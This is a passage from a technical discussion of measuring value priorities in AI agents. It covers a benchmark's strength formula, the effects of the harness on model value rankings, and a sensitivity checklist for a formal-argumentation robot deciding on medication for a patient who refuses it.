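where R sets the scale. Comparing the two adherence scores shows which value the agent favoured. To turn many such comparisons into a ranking, the benchmark gives each value v a strength θᵥ, chosen to fit the formula

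Pr(v is favoured over u) = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ).

For example, if v has strength 3 and u has strength 1, the agent should favour v in about 75% of the tasks where they conflict.

Fourteen recent models had broadly similar values when they ran in the same simple harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. On one list of five moral values, either care or loyalty came first for 11 of them. Changing the harness made a considerable difference. When Dong and colleagues ran three of the models in four harnesses, the adherence score varied by more than one point in 74% of the 93 combinations of model and value. In one test, conformity rose from seventh to second among the basic values for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

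They also tried to impose a new order on the five moral values. Instructions in the prompt put an average of 1.3 values in the intended position, compared with 3.7 for instructions stored as a "skill" in the harness. This comparison favours skills, because each model's skill result is the best from three harnesses. The advantage also seems not to hold for every model, since the reported averages and individual results imply that skills raised GPT-5.4 from zero correct positions to five and Kimi K2.5 from one to three, but left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at three.

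### Applying these measures to arguing agents

The measure of value priority would be especially useful for an agent with an explicit value order. A designer could run the agent on many conflicts, infer an order from its behaviour and compare it with the one she installed. If the robot ranks autonomy first but behaves as if health came first, she should look for a mislabelled action or a missing argument. If an agent never departs from its ranking, the formula would make the ratio between two strengths grow without limit, but simple counts are enough in that case. For an agent such as the Jiminy, whose priorities depend on context, she would have to analyse each context separately, because a correct change of priority would otherwise look like inconsistency.

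The designer can also change the harness by replacing the sensors, the planner or the program that extracts arguments from text, while keeping the arguments and value order fixed. If the decision changes, the new component has altered what reached the argument graph.

The first step of AMAeval is the more valuable one to borrow. Once a formal agent has a precept and the facts, it can already calculate whether an action complies. But no theorem establishes that a precept or label is a sensible reading of a value such as autonomy, so it would be worth having people rate those readings for each kind of situation.

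### A sensitivity checklist

A designer can also examine a single decision by changing its inputs and recording when the outcome changes:

1. Reverse each uncertain fact, rebuild the arguments and note which reversals matter.
2. Move each weight through the range that reasonable people might choose, and record where the decision changes. In the medication case with Baldi and colleagues' numbers, the robot withholds the drug until the weight of the risk rises above 9, the weight of the refusal.
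3. Try every value order that a stakeholder would defend.
4. Remove each argument in turn. Then add an unanswered objection to each accepted argument, and if this would overturn the decision, ask someone with a different view whether such an objection exists.
5. Repeat the tests with two changes at once.

The medication case shows why the last item matters, though it is easy to skip. The table varies the value order and two arguments: M, that the patient's refusal rests on a mistake, and K, that even a mistaken refusal deserves respect. Here K cancels M's attack on the refusal.

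| Arguments besides G and N | No value order | Beneficence first | Autonomy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Give | Give | Give |
| M and K | Deadlock | Give | Withhold |
| None | Deadlock | Give | Withhold |

Suppose the robot starts with M and no value order, so it decides to give the medication. Ranking autonomy first leaves that decision unchanged. Adding K or removing M produces a deadlock. No single change makes the robot withhold the drug, but it does so if autonomy is ranked first and K is added or M is removed. The designer should therefore record that the decision holds under every value order only while M is true and nobody has raised K. The designer should also have the robot check both points with the nurse before it acts.
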